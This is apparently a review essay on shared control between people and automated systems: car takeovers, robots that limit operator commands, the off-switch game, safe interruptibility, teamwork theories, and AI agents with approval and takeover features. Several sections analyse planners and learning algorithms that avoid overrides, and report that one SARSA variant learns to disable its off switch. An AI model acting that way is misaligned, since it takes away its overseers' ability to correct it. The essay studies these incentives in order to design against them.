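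The higher score is not separate evidence of a better journey. The reward function gives nothing for manual driving, and the simulated car handled every incident safely, so participants could lose points only by taking over. The car's safe handling also meant that no takeover could have corrected a mistake. Because of ethical restrictions, the online videos showed no crashes or near misses either. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a planner discourages takeovers in a car that sometimes makes mistakes.

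### Accepting commands but blocking unsafe ones

Instead of avoiding overrides, a machine can accept them within limits. Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, describe a robot that adds the operator's commands to its own:

u = uᵣ + κ · uₕ

Here uᵣ is the robot's own command, uₕ is the operator's, and κ is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden region. With a safety distance of 1 metre and a 1-metre buffer beyond it, κ is 1 at 2 metres, 0.5 at 1.5 metres, about 0.07 at 1.25 metres and 0 at 1 metre. The operator's influence fades smoothly as the robot approaches a forbidden region. Guo and colleagues prove that the robot stays out of forbidden regions whatever the operator does, provided its own controller steers away from the boundaries of those regions.

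The robot has "hard" rules, such as avoiding a certain room, and "soft" rules, such as avoiding a certain corridor if possible. A region is forbidden if entering it would make the hard rules impossible to satisfy. The operator can make the robot break a soft rule, and the robot then gives the soft rules less weight in later plans.

In a simulated office, an operator drove the robot through the corridor it preferred to avoid, and the robot later used that corridor on its own. When the operator tried for 100 seconds to drive it towards the forbidden room, κ fell towards 0 and the robot continued with its plan. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot in an office. These runs demonstrated the method but did not test how well people work with it.

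The obvious objection is that the robot, rather than the operator, may be wrong. It uses its rules and its own map to work out which regions are forbidden, and Guo and colleagues assume that the map is incomplete. If the map wrongly marks a safe room as dangerous, the operator cannot drive the robot in, even if they can see that the room is safe. If a hazard is missing from the map, the controller will not stop the operator from driving the robot into it.

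Whether a machine should block a command depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose obeying an unsafe command does 100 units of harm and blocking a safe one does 10. The machine should block a command that looks unsafe unless the chance that it has misjudged the command exceeds about 91%. If the operator is trying to get a robot out of a burning building, blocking a safe command might do 500 units of harm, and the robot should block only if that chance is below about 17%. A hard rule would treat both cases the same way. The international rule for automated lane keeping requires that drivers be able to override the system, but it also allows the system to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it has detected that the input risks an imminent collision. A false detection could block a safe command.

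### The incentive to avoid being corrected

A machine that accepts every override may still plan to avoid them. Suppose route A takes 10 minutes, with a 30% chance of an override that adds 5 minutes, and route B takes 11 minutes with no overrides. The expected times are 11.5 and 11 minutes, so the planner chooses B. This is a good choice if the overrides on A would have been mistakes, such as a nervous driver braking for an empty crossing.

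But suppose the driver would have taken over to correct a mistake. On 30% of trips, the car has misheard the address. Route A passes a familiar turning, where the driver notices the mistake and takes the wheel. On route B, the driver notices only on arrival and loses 40 minutes, so the true expected time is 11 + 0.3 × 40 = 23 minutes. The planner still calculates 11 because its model assumes the address is correct, and it therefore chooses route B, where the driver can't correct the mistake in time.

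The planner in this example only compares journey times. Its model counts the override as a delay and includes no goal of escaping supervision. Sheng and colleagues' reward function creates a similar incentive because it gives points for successful automated driving and none for manual driving.

The opposite incentive is also possible. In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, the machine incurs a penalty of *a* for requesting a handover but none when the person overrides it. In the middle row of the table, the person should be in control, but the best policy is for the machine not to request a handover and to let the person take over, even though the attempt fails 30% of the time. A designer can prevent this by setting *a* to zero, which makes a handover at least as good as an override.

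### Uncertainty about what the person wants

A planner that accounts for the chance that its address is wrong has a reason to choose route A. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies this reasoning in a simple setting. A robot is considering an action but is uncertain of the action's value to a person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

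Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the result is 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, or 8 on average. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the person's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

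This result holds only if the robot is uncertain about what the person wants and the person is reasonably good at deciding. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so waiting is better than acting only if e is below one third. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so any chance of error makes waiting worse than acting.

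Too much uncertainty also causes problems. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a very unsure robot has a strong incentive to defer, but may be too inefficient to be useful. A car, for example, might ask the driver to confirm the address at every junction.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a person who communicates preferences to the robot, which uses them to estimate how much the person values each outcome. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty alone is not enough. In the numerical example, a robot facing a person who is wrong half the time would still act without waiting. The paper warns against building AI systems on learning models that ignore uncertainty,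 and leaves repeated interactions for later work.

In the route example, route A can be the better choice even if only some overrides are corrections. If a share q of the overrides on route A correct a wrong address, the expected time by route B is 11 + 0.3 × q × 40 minutes, and route A is better when q is above about 4%. But the designer has to include the possibility of a wrong address in the model. If the model includes uncertainty only about traffic, the planner would still treat every override as a delay.

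### Learning that ignores interruptions

Another approach is to make the machine indifferent to overrides. Researchers have studied this mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trying actions and observing the rewards or costs. Orseau and Armstrong introduced a formal definition of safe interruptibility in 2016. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a learned policy safely interruptible if it would eventually collect the best possible rewards without further interruptions. At first, some interruptions must fail to take effect so that the program can learn what happens without them, but they become fully reliable in the long run.

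Q-learning, a common algorithm, meets this definition if the program explores enough. This is because it estimates the cost of an action by adding the immediate cost to the estimated cost of the best action in the next state, even if a different action follows. A related algorithm, SARSA, uses the estimate for the action that actually comes next.

Suppose the car has learned that, once on route A, it needs 10 more minutes if it continues and 15 if it pulls over. The driver makes it pull over on 30% of trips. Q-learning uses the lower figure and estimates route A at 10 minutes. A version of SARSA that records the action the car selected also estimates 10. A version that records what the car actually did estimates 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5. If route B takes 11 minutes, the first two programs take route A and the third takes route B.

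*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses such differences using an MDP in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. It finds that some common algorithms ignore these changes completely, while others try to varying degrees to avoid changes that reduce their reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that summarises this work, reports that the version of SARSA based on executed actions tries to disable the off switch. A designer can therefore prevent some of this behaviour by choosing a suitable algorithm.

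These results describe what the algorithms learn in the long run, so they do not guarantee good behaviour early in training. Another difficulty is that in systems with several learners, interruptions can change the joint policy the group learns. Even when indifference works, it limits what a system can learn. A car that ignores interruptions will keep choosing route A, where the driver can correct it, but it will not learn from the corrections that it often has the wrong address. A competence-aware system does learn from overrides, but it also penalizes them and so has a reason to avoid them.

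A planner with an explicit override model is not indifferent to overrides either, since it includes the expected delay and calculates 11.5 minutes for route A instead of 10. Removing overrides from the model would fix this, but the electric car would then no longer charge before a possible detour. A designer could instead use the override probabilities only to check that the car stays out of dead ends, and leave the 5-minute delay out of the comparison between routes. The car would then prepare for overrides without avoiding the roads where they are likely. It would choose route A, at 10 minutes against 11 for the alternative, and lose half a minute on average if every override there were a mistake.

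## Shared plans and communication between person and machine

A car that charges its battery for a possible detour has prepared for what the driver might do, but the driver may also have plans that depend on the car. Suppose the car plans to hand over control at the third exit, while the driver thinks it can drive the whole way and plans to sleep until it arrives. Each plan would work if its assumption about the other party were correct, but together they leave the car at the roadside with the driver asleep.

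The two plans can be free of conflict and still not form a joint plan. A driver who planned to stay awake and read would not get in the car's way, but nobody would have agreed to take the wheel. Grosz and Kraus (1996) argue in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* that a joint plan therefore cannot be reduced to a set of individual plans. It also needs beliefs and intentions about the other party, which they think designers have to build in from the start.

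### What a shared plan requires

Grosz and Kraus use the example of Kate and Dan, who are making dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe, but they have to notice if they both need the same pan at the same time. They both have to know how they will make the dessert.

In this theory, called SharedPlans, a group has a collaborative plan if it meets these requirements:

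- The members mutually believe that they will use a particular method, or "recipe", though some of its steps may still be open.
- Each member intends that the group perform the action, and that the others succeed in their parts.
- Each part has a plan of its own, which belongs to one member or to several.

Mutual belief means that both parties believe something, each believes that the other does, and so on. If the car and the driver both plan to take the third exit, but the driver thinks the car has chosen the fourth, the driver may keep reading as the car approaches the third.

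The second requirement involves an unusual kind of intention. Dan intends that Kate succeed in making the appetizer, though he does not intend to make it himself, so he has a reason to leave her the pan. A planner can approximate this by penalizing plans that would make things difficult for the driver later. Such a penalty would favor slowing down before a handover. The two-controller model has no such penalty because it assumes a perfect driver.

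In the route problem, the car can plan the motorway and the driver can plan the local roads, like the lasagna and the appetizer. The handover is like the dessert, since the car and the driver both need the details of where and how it will happen. They can leave some details open at first. For example, the car might announce at the start that the driver will have to drive the last part, then name the exit once it has traffic data. SharedPlans specifies what the two must eventually agree on, but it does not compute the plan. Grosz and Kraus offer it as a specification for designers.

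### The duty to tell a partner

Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions (1991) deals more directly with what happens when a shared goal ends. They compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs, but the drivers in a convoy also have a common goal. According to the summary by Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), a team is jointly committed to a goal p under three conditions:

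- The members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
- They mutually know that they all want it to become true.
- Until they mutually know that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each holds it as a "weak goal".

A member with a weak goal either still wants p, or has privately discovered that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this mutually known. If the car detects that the road to the address is closed, it has to tell the driver rather than just drop the destination and park, and it has to try again if the driver didn't hear. A driver who decides to go somewhere else has the same duty to inform the car.

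Some of these duties begin before there is a joint commitment. One member makes a request, and the commitment forms only if all the others confirm. Even before they confirm, the member who made the request must tell them if the goal becomes irrelevant. For example, a car that has asked the driver to take over for roadworks should cancel the request if it finds that the roadworks have gone.

Tambe turned to this theory after his simulated military helicopters repeatedly failed to work as a team. In one exercise, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home without its company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest waited indefinitely for its report. Writing a special rule for each failure did not help much, because larger missions produced new failures. Tambe's program, STEAM, instead has about 300 general teamwork rules, which he used for two kinds of helicopter mission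 and for simulated football.

### When a message is worth sending

Constant messages would make a car unpleasant to use. As *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) notes, joint intentions theory does not specify a precise policy for reaching mutual belief. One earlier system, by Jennings, told its partners that a goal was achieved as soon as it believed so. STEAM sends a message only if

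τ · C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that the others do not already know the fact, C_mt is the cost of the resulting misunderstanding, and C_c is the cost of the message. The helicopters do not announce each waypoint in clear weather, because everyone can see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They do report enemy tanks, since missing one could be disastrous.

Suppose a driver who misses the end of the motorway causes a 20-minute wait, and a message is as unpleasant as 2 extra minutes of travel. If the driver is watching the road, τ might be 0.05. A message would save 1 minute on average, so the car should stay silent. If the driver is watching a film, τ might be 0.9, and a message would save 18 minutes on average, so the car should send one.

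STEAM would miss this difference, because it assumes that teammates in the same place see the same things. This is reasonable for its programs, which have identical sensors, but a driver and a car in the same place can have very different information. STEAM also uses only rough values such as "low" and "high", and takes the costs as given.

A second version of the rule covers facts that the sender is unsure about. If δ is the probability that the shared activity really has to end, and C_n is the nuisance of ending it needlessly, the sender should announce the end only if

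δ · τ · C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) · C_n

Suppose the car estimates a 30% chance that it cannot handle the roadworks ahead, the driver is watching a film, and a needless takeover causes 10 minutes' worth of annoyance. The left side is 5.4 and the right side is 9, so the car should not request a takeover yet. STEAM can send a weaker message about a possible threat, such as "you may have to take over soon". If this avoids half the cost of a misunderstanding, it saves 2.7 minutes on average, more than the message's cost of 2 minutes.

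In both versions, a message's value depends only on the information it carries, but a message to a person can also change their attention. Pant and colleagues' attention queries gave the players no information, so STEAM would never have sent them under its rule, but the queries sped up distracted players' later answers. A planner that works with a person needs to account for both effects.

### When the two parties see different things

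A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, models a team whose members have different information. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; journal version 2002) define it in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* by extending the POMDP to m decision-makers. The next state and the team's reward depend on everyone's actions. Each member then receives a separate observation and follows a local policy, which chooses actions based only on that member's observations so far.

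When the driver may take over, the car can't plan using only its estimate of the road, because its best action also depends on what the driver will do, which depends on what the driver has seen.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each party has two actions and two possible observations, and takes its first action before observing anything. A three-step local policy involves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, so each party has 2⁷, or 128, possible policies, and the pair has 16,384 combinations. With five steps, each policy involves 31 choices, and the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

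Bernstein and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more members, even when the number of steps is limited. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and an exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. In practice, designers must settle for approximate plans, very short ones, or problems with a special structure. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out exact solutions to small problems.

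*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies some easier cases. If the members' observations together reveal the whole state, and neither member affects the other's part of the state or observations, the problem is only NP-complete. If there is also a single goal state and costs are uniform, it can be solved in polynomial time. But a driver and a car steer the same vehicle, so they affect each other. Sharing every observation instantly and at no cost would reduce the problem to an ordinary POMDP, but messages that take 10 seconds don't meet that condition.

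### Whether these models suit one controller at a time

Wray and colleagues call their two-controller model "quite distinct" from SharedPlans, Tambe's work on teamwork and Dec-POMDPs because exactly one party is in control at a time, the model has to represent transfers of control explicitly, and the planner has to work out in advance how to use each party's abilities.

Despite the first two reasons, a Dec-POMDP could represent the route problem. A designer could record in the state who has control, let only that controller's actions move the car, and include the transfer probability ρ in the transition function. But the program would then have to search through pairs of policies, while the two-controller model has a single planner that can use ordinary methods. A better objection than any of the three seems to be that a Dec-POMDP solution would also include a policy for the driver, who would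 have to follow it for the car's policy to work as calculated.

STEAM also takes account of abilities. If the lead helicopter crashes, the others look for a teammate who can lead and whose current duties are not critical. But they do this after the failure, whereas the route planner decides beforehand which roads will need the driver. The claim is therefore right about planning in advance, though STEAM's method would be useful if a driver fell ill and the car had to find a remote assistant.

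Because the two-controller model puts exactly one controller in charge at a time, it also cannot represent help from the other, such as a driver telling the car that the object ahead is a plastic bag while the car continues to drive. It does not represent what the driver believes about the plan either. SharedPlans and joint intentions cover these matters most fully, so a designer could use them for the handover and the two-controller model for the route.

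The machine's hardware also has to ensure that only one party is in control. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes a "tug-of-war" between competing plans in the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The aircraft's MCAS software wrongly registered too steep an angle and pushed the nose down, while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The system had no means of detecting this conflict. Recording a single controller in a planner's state would not have helped, because the software and the pilots could both still move the same control surfaces.

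### Messages with a deadline

Zilberstein argues that a shared plan for a person and a semi-autonomous system has to include the messages between them as well as their actions, and these messages take time. Suppose a car needs 15 seconds to stop safely and has two messages for the driver, each taking 10 seconds including the wait for a response. If the driver responds to neither, the car stops 10 + 10 + 15 = 35 seconds after the first message begins, so that message must begin at least 35 seconds before the car reaches the end of the road where it can drive itself.

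| Seconds left | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Keeps driving and gives the first message | Takes the wheel if ready |
| 25 | Keeps driving and gives a more urgent message | Takes the wheel if ready |
| 15 | Begins to stop | Can still take the wheel |
| 0 | Stands still and waits | Takes over when ready |

Choosing the messages is the handover problem described earlier, but the route planner has to reserve time for them and convert that time into a distance. At 110 km/h, the car covers about 611 metres during the 20 seconds that the two messages take. If it then brakes evenly to a stop over 15 seconds, it covers another 229 metres, so the first message must begin about 840 metres before the end of the road. A planner that assumed full speed for all 35 seconds would begin the message about 1,070 metres before the end, which is earlier than necessary but safe.

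Suppose a driver who has been steering switches the automation on with only 30 seconds left. The car reserves 15 seconds for stopping, which leaves time for only one message. With the response rates used earlier, an alarm alone would succeed 70% of the time, compared with 85% for a chime followed by an alarm. With 20 seconds left, the car has no time for any message, so it should decline to take control.

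The driver also needs time to look at the road. Zilberstein cites research showing that drivers who do not scan a bend about 5 to 8 seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough. If the local road begins with a bend, a driver who responds at the end of the second message still has 15 seconds, so the plan above needs no change. But a slower car that could stop in 4 seconds would have to start its messages 28 seconds before the bend, instead of 24, to give the driver 8 seconds to scan it.

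After the driver takes the wheel, the car should confirm that it has stopped steering. Otherwise, if the driver was only resting their hands on the wheel, the car could stop steering while the driver thinks it is still in control.

### Building a plan together

NASA staff used MAPGEN, the mixed-initiative planner, to build plans jointly with the software. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004, then carried out those plans alone.

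*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how a rover's activities were planned each day. The team on Earth had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose the next day's activities and prepare the commands. Scientists requested more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its time or power would be wasted. A staff member used MAPGEN to turn the requests into a plan, then had to defend it at an approval meeting.

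MAPGEN could plan everything automatically, add selected observations to an existing plan, or place a single activity near a time the user chose. The fully automatic option produced plans with nearly as many observations as possible, but the staff rarely used it. Its plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the meeting. They also didn't reflect preferences missing from the model, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing. Adding a few observations at a time led to similar plans, but the staff understood these better because they had watched them being built.

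MAPGEN also preserved the user's earlier work where possible. If someone moved an activity, the program adjusted dependent activities and kept the rest as close as possible to their previous times. Bresina (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, reports that experience with the program influenced M-SLICE, a system designed for the Mars Science Laboratory mission, which later landed the Curiosity rover.

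The staff had hours to discuss a plan, and none of them could take over the rover's steering. But a driver can change a car's plan while the car is carrying it out. For example, changing the destination on the motorway may remove the exit planned for a handover. Users of software agents can also edit an agent's plan halfway through a task.

### Catching up after a takeover

When the driver who left the motorway to visit a shop switches the automation back on, even a complete policy may not be enough, because it is for the old destination and the driver may now want to go elsewhere. The car therefore has to infer why the driver took over as well as what they did.

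In *Planning Challenges in Human-Robot Teaming*, Talamadupula (2014) writes that the main challenges for planners that work with people include using information about the person's plan and intentions, handling changes in goals and surroundings, and working with incomplete models. His example is a robot searching a burning building for injured people, under a remote commander who may send new goals or report that a wing has collapsed. The robot has to adapt to this news while respecting its commitments to the team.

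The car can use Bayes' rule to compare explanations for why the driver left the motorway. Suppose the chance of an errand is initially 70% and the chance of a new destination is 30%. The driver then parks outside a shop for ten minutes, which 80% of drivers on an errand would do but only 20% of drivers with a new destination. The probability of an errand rises to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90.

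If driving to the wrong address would waste 30 minutes, continuing without asking wastes an average of about 2.9 minutes. Asking "still going to the same address?" might be as bad as a 1-minute delay, so the car should ask. Suppose, however, that the driver first heads back towards the motorway, which 90% of drivers on an errand would do, but only 10% of other drivers. The probability of an errand then rises to about 0.99, the average time wasted by not asking falls to about 0.4 minutes, and the car should no longer ask.

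The reason for a takeover also affects how the car should drive afterwards. If the driver changed lanes to read a sign, the car can move back as soon as it regains control, but it should not if they were avoiding debris that its sensors missed, even though its new position is the same in both cases.

When an unexpected message shows that the other teammates have moved on, STEAM searches ahead in its plan to rejoin them. It tries to work out only whether a teammate still intends to do its part, not every detail of what the teammate is doing. This works because all the teammates run the same kind of plan. But what a driver is doing at a shop may not appear anywhere in the car's plan, so the car has to consider explanations from outside the plan.

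Once the car has chosen an explanation, it can change the plan as little as possible, as MAPGEN does. If the driver already expects to take over at the third exit, a new plan that keeps this exit requires no further agreement. The car has to tell the driver if the new plan uses the fourth exit instead, even if this makes the journey shorter.

### Plans that a person can predict

A driver who knows when the car will hand over control can finish a chapter or put down a drink beforehand. Cleland-Huang and colleagues, whose system coordinates drones in emergencies, distinguish two kinds of transparency. A machine is observable if people can see how its task is progressing, and predictable if they can see what it plans to do next. Cleland-Huang and colleagues recommend continuously updated displays, because a fixed picture can be out of date within seconds.

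Predictability may justify a slightly slower route. Suppose the quickest route takes 10 minutes and includes a handover at an unfamiliar exit, where handovers succeed 60% of the time. A route through the exit that the driver uses every day takes 11 minutes, and handovers there succeed 80% of the time because the driver expects them. If a failed handover adds 20 minutes, the expected times are 18 and 15 minutes, so the car should use the familiar exit. A planner will find this advantage only if its estimate of the driver's response depends on what the driver expects.

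If a plan has to be surprising, the machine can explain it. Bresina and colleagues watched MAPGEN in use, and the clearest lesson they drew was that it needed to give better explanations. The staff especially wanted to know why the program could not do something, such as fit in an activity at a certain time. MAPGEN could display a minimal set of conflicting constraints, but during planning such a set might contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used this feature.

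Bresina and colleagues then worked on shortening the explanations. One step merges the details that determine how long an activity takes, and another merges chains of constraints that the user already knows. Together, these steps typically cut an explanation to about a tenth of its length. An explanation of a conflict with 300 constraints would still contain about 30. A planner on Earth might work through those before a meeting, but a driver could not read them in the last 35 seconds on the motorway. The car should explain an unusual exit when it chooses the route, and use the countdown only to tell the driver what to do.

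## AI agents that share a computer with their user

An employee who wants a seat on tomorrow's company shuttle can ask an AI agent to book it. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as clicking a link, running code or editing a file. The employee may have to enter the card details, and may also take over the mouse and pick a different seat while the agent is working. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a Microsoft research prototype that shares a web browser with its user.

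The user of such an agent can stop it, take over its browser, edit a file the agent is also editing, or answer its question several hours later. The planners in earlier sections assign probabilities to events like these. A language-model agent usually has no explicit operator model. Its training, its written instructions and the software around it determine how it deals with its user.

Magentic-UI's instructions about the user fit into one paragraph. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns each step of a task to one of several other agents, using a short description of what each can do. The user has a similar description, as someone who can operate the same browser, cannot write or run code, and can help with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. The Orchestrator should ask the user for help only after the other agents have done their best. These instructions cover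 roughly what the capability function ψ covers in the two-controller model, but they don't include how soon the user will answer. Mozannar and colleagues settled on the wording by trying the system out, because they had no data on when an interruption is the right choice.

### A test in which the user also has to act

Many tests of customer-service agents let the user provide information but not change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets both the user and the agent act. In one scenario, a customer reports a problem with a mobile phone. The agent can look up the account and enable roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode.

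The benchmark is a Dec-POMDP, a model for teams whose members have different information. The agent and the customer each have their own tools and observations, and in each turn one of them either uses a tool or sends a message. The reward depends on the final state, for example whether the phone has mobile data. Barres and colleagues combined small faults into 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them. Another language model, GPT-4.1, simulated the customer.

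In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks as the agent, o4-mini solved 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. Barres and colleagues then gave the agent all the tools, including the customer's, so that it could work alone. The success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini. Having to guide a customer therefore caused a large share of the failures, though GPT-4.1 still failed about half the tasks when it worked alone.

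Some of the simulated customers had a written personality. One was a 41-year-old office administrator comfortable with ordinary phone functions, and another was a 64-year-old retired librarian flustered by technical terms. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. Their results with a customer who had no written personality were about as bad as with the librarian, or worse.

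Newer models have almost eliminated these failures. In May 2026, LLM Stats' benchmark page *Tau2 Telecom* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Each task used one of the three kinds of customer, chosen at random, so even if all of Opus 4.6's failures involved the librarian, it would have failed only about 2% of the librarian's tasks. An agent can evidently handle an unskilled customer on this test without a separate operator model.

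A score of 99.3% is higher than the original simulator should have allowed. Barres and colleagues checked 50 conversations and found three in which the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented success. That error rate would limit any agent to about 94%. The sample was small, and later runs may have used a better simulator or corrected tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the successor that Barres dates to March 2026, includes fixes to the existing tasks.

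The more serious limitation is that the simulated customer is always available and uses the phone mainly when the agent asks. Since the two take turns, the customer cannot interfere while the agent is acting. The benchmark thus tests something close to a handover with a willing operator, and hardly tests overrides.

*τ-Voice* removes the strict turns by extending the benchmark to spoken conversations in which both parties can talk at once. GPT-5 with reasoning solved 85% of the tasks in text, while voice agents solved 31–51% with clean audio. Some of this gap may come from mishearing rather than interruptions.

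It is also unclear how closely simulated users resemble people. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four annotators saw pairs of sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing. But a simulated user can look convincing in a transcript and still react differently from a person when the agent makes a mistake. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares the two more directly. It replaces the simulated user in the original τ-bench with people, keeps the agent and the scoring the same, and measures how much the simulated user's behaviour differs from theirs.

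### Taking over the browser

Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, had a takeover mode for passwords and payment details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent asked the user to take over at these points and did not take screenshots of what the user entered. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality* adds that Operator asked permission for important actions and had a "watch mode" in which users could follow everything it did on sensitive sites, such as email.

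These arrangements closely match the four levels in Basich and colleagues' competence-aware system. Takeover mode is "no autonomy", a permission request is "verified autonomy", watch mode is "supervised autonomy", and the agent handled most other steps unsupervised. But the level depended on the kind of action or website, while a competence-aware system also learns from how a particular person responds. OpenAI has continued to work on permission requests, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on user confirmations and on avoiding accidental destruction of data.

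Turning off screenshots while the user is in control protects the user's password, but it also prevents the agent from seeing what else the user does. Suppose the user takes over to pay for a parcel and also changes the delivery address from home to the office. If the next page doesn't show the address, the agent may later arrange for someone to be at home to receive it. The car has a similar difficulty after a driver's detour, but it can record where the driver went.

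In Magentic-UI, the user can take control of the browser immediately at any moment, so an override almost always succeeds. An on-screen notice then prompts the user to tell the agent about any changes. In joint intentions theory, both parties have a duty to report such changes, but Magentic-UI relies on the user remembering to do so.

### Editing and approving a plan

Magentic-UI shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or request changes by text, and must accept the plan before work starts. During the task, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If it needs a new plan, it asks the user to approve that too.

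A separate program, the action guard, decides which actions need approval. Developers label each type of action in advance:

- If it is never irreversible, such as scrolling, the agent carries it out.
- If it is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, the user has to approve it.
- If it may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, another language model decides whether to ask the user.

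The guard checks one action at a time, while a planner that avoids dead ends also checks where a series of actions will lead. For example, an agent could use up a website's limited login attempts through clicks that each look harmless, and then be unable to finish the task.

Mozannar and colleagues used simulated users to test how much an agent benefits from help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own, 42.6% with a simulated user running on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan. It asked the user with the plan for help in only 10% of the tasks.

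These gains may overstate the value of occasional help. When the agent gave no final answer, the simulated user gave one. This happened in 18% of the tasks with the better-informed user, or about 29 questions, while the total improvement was about 35 questions. Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound because real users can also step in without being asked. But real users can also be away or give bad advice, so the benefit could be smaller.

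The researchers then observed 12 people who each used the agent for three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. The participants liked editing the plan beforehand, mostly to add personal preferences. Changing it during the task worked less reliably, and three participants were disappointed that the agent did not apply their changes. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had just requested the change themselves.

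When participants returned to a task after attending to another, four found it easy to understand what the agent had done. Two found it difficult, one of whom said it was hard to catch up after missing a point. Two other participants asked for a summary. A driver who looks up from a film has a similar problem catching up, but a software agent can usually wait while the user reads a summary.

### Assigning steps to the user

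*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor for researchers in which an agent proposes a plan and assigns each step to itself or the user. The user can change these assignments. When the agent reaches one of the user's steps, it pauses and highlights the step. If the user edits the result of an earlier step, the agent can redo the later steps using the edited result.

The default assignments come from interviews and exercises with nine doctoral students, who wanted the agent to search for papers but preferred to do higher-level reasoning themselves. These defaults are a simple model of what operators want to do, but not of how well or how quickly they do it.

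In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and a chat window with the same agent. They rated how easily they could steer the agent on a five-point scale, and the median was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with the chat window, a significant difference. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent about a third of the session passively reading results, compared with just over half with the chat window. They edited 28 of the 86 completed steps and reassigned 15.

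In the laboratory sessions, most participants gave nearly all the steps to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do and others because they had little time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and assigned more steps to themselves, such as reading important papers closely or developing the main idea. An operator model based on the laboratory sessions would therefore have wrongly predicted how the same people divided the work a short time later.

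### How often users approve and interrupt

Laboratory studies of 12 or 16 people cannot show what users do in months of ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users must approve each action by default but can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

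Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action beforehand and instead monitor the work and step in when necessary. If so, automatic approval has not caused the loss of engagement that can affect drivers.

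The same figures could arise if experienced users gave the agent longer tasks. If every user interrupted 1% of actions, the chance of an interruption would be 4.9% in a turn with five actions and 8.6% in a turn with nine, even though nobody was watching more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that more challenging tasks may explain part of the increase.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the two kinds of stop had different causes. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

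| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
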